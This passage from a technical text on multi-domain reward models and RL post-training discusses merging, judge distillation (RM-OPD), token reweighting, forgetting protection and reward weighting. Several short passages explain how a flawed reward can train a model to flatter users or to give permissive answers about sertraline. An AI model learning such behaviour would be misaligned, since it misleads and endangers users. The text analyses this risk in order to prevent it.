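Lin and colleagues merged a reward model based on Llama 2 7B with MAmmoTH-7B, a mathematics model. On the original RewardBench, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 85.2% in mathematics and from 78.9% to 84.1% in code. It fell from 47.6% to 44.7% on difficult chat prompts and from 44.6% to 43.8% in safety. They do not regard these losses as significant, although merging in two other specialist models also lowered both scores. Safety accuracy was already below chance before the merge, and adding the mathematics model did not improve it.

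Merging improved the reward model's accuracy more than it improved the answers the model selected. When the merged model chose the best of 16 solutions to school mathematics problems, it was right 40.5% of the time, up from 35.3%. With a different reward model, based on Mistral, merging raised accuracy on mathematics pairs by 30 points, from 55.0% to 85.0%, but raised best-of-16 results by only 2.4 points.

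Merging can also change the gaps between scores. As Lin and colleagues gave a coding model more weight in the merge, the gap between the scores of good and bad programs steadily shrank. Without normalisation, smaller gaps would slow a policy's learning. Lin and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the merged models, and they tested only mathematics and code.

For the sertraline question, a developer could try merging in a medical model, which might help the merged model detect a dangerous plan more reliably. But its final layer would still come from a reward model fitted to raters' choices, so if raters liked permissive replies, the merged model might keep scoring them highly.

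### Teaching one judge from three specialists

Reward models that cover several domains can gain accuracy in one and lose it in another. Su and colleagues, who trained the reasoning judges described earlier, measured this by adding one domain at a time to the training data of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The first four rows of the table give the model's accuracy on the original RewardBench, and the last row is for their method, RM-OPD.

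| Judge's training | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| RM-OPD, all three domains | 84.1 | 95.8 | 95.0 |

Training the judge on mathematics improved its performance on code but made it slightly worse at safety. Adding the other two domains then lowered its mathematics score by 3.8 points. The judge still scored well above its starting point in every domain, so the domains interfered with one another but did not cancel the benefit of training.

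One explanation is that domains pull the shared weights in different directions. Let g_d be the gradient of domain d's loss and w_d its share of the training mixture. A small step of size η then changes the loss in domain e by roughly

−η · [w_e‖g_e‖² + Σ w_d(g_e · g_d)]

where the sum covers all the other domains. The first term is the progress that domain e makes from its own data. The dot product g_e · g_d is negative when the two gradients oppose each other. Suppose that safety has a quarter of the mixture and mathematics three-quarters, that the squared length of the safety gradient is 1, and that the dot product is −0.5. The bracket is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so the safety loss rises even though a quarter of the training is about safety. The table alone can't confirm this explanation, because each added domain also reduced the share of training that went to mathematics.

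Su and colleagues point to a second weakness. A judge's reward normally depends only on its verdict, so a poor critique that happens to reach the right verdict gets the same reward as a sound one.

RM-OPD first trains a separate specialist for each domain by reinforcement learning. A student, starting from the same base model, then writes its own judgements, and the specialist for the relevant domain assesses every token. The signal for a token is

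ln(specialist's probability) − ln(student's probability)

with limits on very large values. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. At a specialist probability of 0.1 the signal would be −1.10. The student therefore gets feedback on its reasoning as well as its verdict, and the three domains no longer compete through a single sparse reward. NVIDIA used the same kind of distillation to combine its Nemotron 3.5 teachers into one policy.

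Judgements about mathematics were the longest, so they supplied 63% of the student's tokens, against 22% for code and 15% for safety. Su and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's signal by its domain's target share of tokens divided by that domain's actual share. With a target of one-third each, a mathematics token would have a weight of 0.53 and a safety token a weight of 2.26. They also show each specialist, but not the student, a list of criteria for its domain. For safety, these cover both harmful assistance and needless refusals. The criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, and the student's judgements became about a quarter longer.

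The next table averages four tests in each domain, again with the DeepSeek base model.

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 65.5 |
| Three separate specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-OPD without reweighting | 86.1 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| RM-OPD | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The combined judge matched the specialists on average and beat the safety specialist by 2.2 points. Reweighting accounted for 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety, with almost no loss in mathematics.

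Results were less even with Qwen2.5-7B as the base. On RewardBench 2's mathematics items, the specialist scored 62.8%, the combined judge 54.1%, and a judge trained on all the domains together 47.0%. Even with the DeepSeek base, joint training beat RM-OPD on one set of creative writing comparisons, 67.7% to 65.0%. All these figures measure judging accuracy, which is a weak guide to what a policy will learn. The specialists also needed about 74,000 labelled pairs, and the method cannot correct a domain whose labels are wrong.

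### Long answers and short answers

Even when rewards are accurate in every domain, one domain can dominate a policy's training because its answers are longer. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with SmolLM3-3B-Base, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate example answers in mathematics, code and instruction following. They then trained three copies by reinforcement learning, one in each domain, with rewards from verifiers. Finally, they distilled these three teachers into one student, which learned token by token from its own responses, as in RM-OPD.

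| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| Three separate teachers | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 |
| Teachers' weights merged | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| The same, with four updates per batch | 21.6 | 19.7 | 46.5 | 29.3 |
| Student, all corrections | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |

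Ordinary distillation gave the student 53% of the teacher's improvement in mathematics, 40% in code and only 23% in instruction following. Gao and colleagues first tested whether the teachers disagreed with one another. They had all three teachers assign a probability to every token the student wrote. The highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest for only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the most disputed tokens from training lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.75 points. Disagreement between teachers was therefore probably not the main problem, although gradients can oppose each other even when teachers agree on most tokens.

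Length mattered more, because responses averaged about 10,500 tokens in mathematics and code but 409 in instruction following. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that the student learned from, and every token counted equally in the training loss. Raising that share to a third by sampling alone would have required about 34 times as many instruction-following prompts. The team instead weighted each token, as Su and colleagues did. A token from mathematics or code counted about 0.7 times and a token from instruction following about 33 times.

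Equal token shares still produced unequal updates because the strength of the signal also differed between domains. The signal measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, so it weakens as the two converge, which happened faster in some domains than in others. Within 25 steps, instruction following's share of the total signal fell from 49% to about 9%, while code's share grew from 40% to 64%.

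In distillation, giving more weight to the domain with the weakest signal is a mistake, because a weak signal means the student has little left to learn from that teacher. When Gao and colleagues tried it, the signal from instruction following shrank and its weight rose in response. The student then matched that teacher even more closely, which shrank the signal further. The weight more than tripled, and training collapsed at step 74.

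Their second correction does the opposite, deliberately making the updates unequal to direct more training to domains where the student is still furthest from its teacher. It multiplies each domain's weight by the ratio of its signal to the average across domains, within fixed limits. At one stage the average signals were 0.028 for code, 0.008 for mathematics and 0.003 for instruction following, so the weight for code more than doubled and the weight for instruction following fell to about a quarter of its previous value.

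A third correction deals with outdated signals. To save time, developers often split one batch of responses across several updates, and the student changes after each one. Gao and colleagues recalculated the student's probabilities before every update, which added no measurable overhead.

Switching to four updates per batch raised the student's share of the teachers' average improvement from 35.6% to 54%, and adding all three corrections raised it to 83.4%. Merging the teachers' weights without distillation achieved 72%. The experiment used one small model and three domains with verifiers, so it doesn't show how the corrections would work when one teacher has learned from a poor reward.

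Signal size is a useful guide here because it clearly represents the distance from the teacher. Other measures of training strength can be misleading. For example, Wu and colleagues found that larger gradients tended to come with larger learning gains within a task but not between tasks.

The training mixture can also drift from its targets when some domains finish their responses sooner than others. This happened when Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained a 15-billion-parameter model on five domains at once. Early in training, function calling (requests to use software tools) made up 20.5% of the completed responses against a target of 10%, while logic puzzles made up 5.7% against a target of 15%. Their sampler compares each domain's target with its share so far and adjusts the chance of drawing its next prompt. With those figures, it would multiply function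 calling's planned share by about 0.5 and that of logic by about 2.6, then rescale all five shares to add up to 1. When the team selected its final model, the shares differed from their targets by an average of less than 0.03 percentage points. The team did not run a matching experiment without the correction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Protecting earlier skills

Training one domain after another can cause a different form of interference, in which each stage undoes some of what the previous stage taught. The third version of Llama 2-Chat, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, so Meta added the best responses from all previous versions back into the training data.

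In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) instead changed the training updates and also improved the reward for chat, the domain without a verifier. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, with 8,000 prompts for each. Verifiers scored instruction following and mathematics.

For chat, Zhang and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning, and trained it to imitate 10,000 assessments by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The judge first classifies a prompt as suited to a rubric, such as a request for a travel plan with a fixed budget, or to an overall judgement, such as a request for a story. It then writes the criteria and applies them to every response to that prompt.

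To protect earlier skills, the method records how each completed stage changed the model's weights and extracts the main directions of that change. In later stages, it splits every proposed update into three parts:

- movement along an earlier direction, which it multiplies by 1.2;
- movement against an earlier direction, which it multiplies by 0.2;
- movement unrelated to any of them, which it leaves alone.

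An update of +0.5 along one earlier direction and −0.5 along another would thus become +0.6 and −0.1. The table shows what each component contributed, and its last column averages all eight tests.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| Three stages, simple judge, no protection | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 48.3 |
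| With protection only | 63.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| With the new judge only | 62.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 | 49.4 |
| With both | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 50.7 |

Without protection, the model's instruction-following score fell from 38.6 after the first stage to 36.7 after the third, losing about a fifth of its earlier gain. Protection reduced such losses, but the new judge helped most in chat, the weak domain in this experiment. The judge's better scores alone raised chat performance by 2.9 points, twice as much as protecting the updates did.

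Too much protection was also harmful. When the team removed all movement along or against earlier directions, the model forgot least, but its average over all tests was only 48.7 because it had become too hard to change.

Zhang and colleagues' method scored only slightly higher than the best alternative, which repeatedly distils from the best earlier checkpoints. With Qwen3-4B, the alternative averaged 49.8, which was 0.9 points lower. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 1.0 points, and the difference in chat was 0.9, less than the standard deviation of either method's chat score. Three language models graded the chat tests, so training with a judge that has similar preferences would give a method an advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested only one order of stages, and they acknowledge that their judge's quality depends on the model it imitates.

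Protection is also useful only if the earlier stage taught something worth keeping. If a first stage on user ratings had taught the model to flatter people, the method would shrink later updates to a fifth of their size whenever they happened to reverse that habit.

### How serious the interference is

Some mixed runs don't need such measures. In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, after a long stage of imitation. They compared one mixed run with five separate runs whose weights they merged. Both approaches gave similar results, but the mixed run took 63.7% as much computing time.

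The mixed model beat some specialists. It scored 81.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics specialist, and 60.7% on a tool-use test, compared with 59.1%. It was slightly behind in code, at 63.2% against 65.0%. On a difficult science test, the mathematics specialist did better than the science specialist.

All five domains had verifiers, as did the six that Cheng and colleagues mixed successfully. The runs by Su and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues included safety and chat, which may conflict more with reasoning tasks because they reward different behaviour. But Gao and colleagues also found a large shortfall among three domains with verifiers, so the type of reward can't be the whole explanation. The studies also differed in response length, starting model and amount of training. A developer can't tell whether interference is causing a domain's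 weakness without training that domain separately and comparing the results.

### Extra weight on a wrong reward

Reweighting gives a domain more influence but does not make its reward more accurate. For a weak tilt, as shown earlier, the gain in quality is proportional to the covariance between score and quality. Take the earlier example of a reward for medical advice with a correlation of −0.2 and spreads of 1. Multiplying the reward by a weight then changes quality by

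weight 1: 1 × λ × (−0.2) = −0.2λ

weight 4: 4 × λ × (−0.2) = −0.8λ

The extra weight makes the advice worsen four times as fast. Correcting the reward until its correlation is +0.2 would produce a gain of 0.2λ without any extra weight.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for graders that simply pass or fail each response. Its analysis uses Youden's index:

J = 1 − (share of bad responses that pass) − (share of good responses that fail)

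If J is positive, training moves the policy towards good responses, though more slowly than it would with a perfect grader. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning, and if J is negative, it learns the wrong behaviour. A grader that passes 80% of permissive replies about sertraline and fails 40% of careful ones has a J of −0.2. Adding prompts or increasing token weights would not change J.

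Giving a domain extra weight carries a risk even when its reward correlates positively with quality. The policy's divergence from its starting point grows roughly with the square of the weight, so a weight of 4 makes that domain's divergence about 16 times as large. If the reward is only slightly better than chance, further optimisation may soon lower quality. Balancing methods that follow a teacher have the same weakness because they measure how close the policy is to the teacher, not whether the teacher is right.

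The audit described earlier can help a developer choose a repair. If experts agree with the reward on 56% of the policy's own response pairs, the correlation is about 0.2, and giving that reward more weight may help for a while. At 44% agreement, the correlation is about −0.2 and more weight does harm. About 540 pairs are enough to tell 56% from chance, with the same significance level and power as before. Where agreement is no better than chance, the developer should stop training on that reward until it improves, and meanwhile rely on whatever transfers from other domains.
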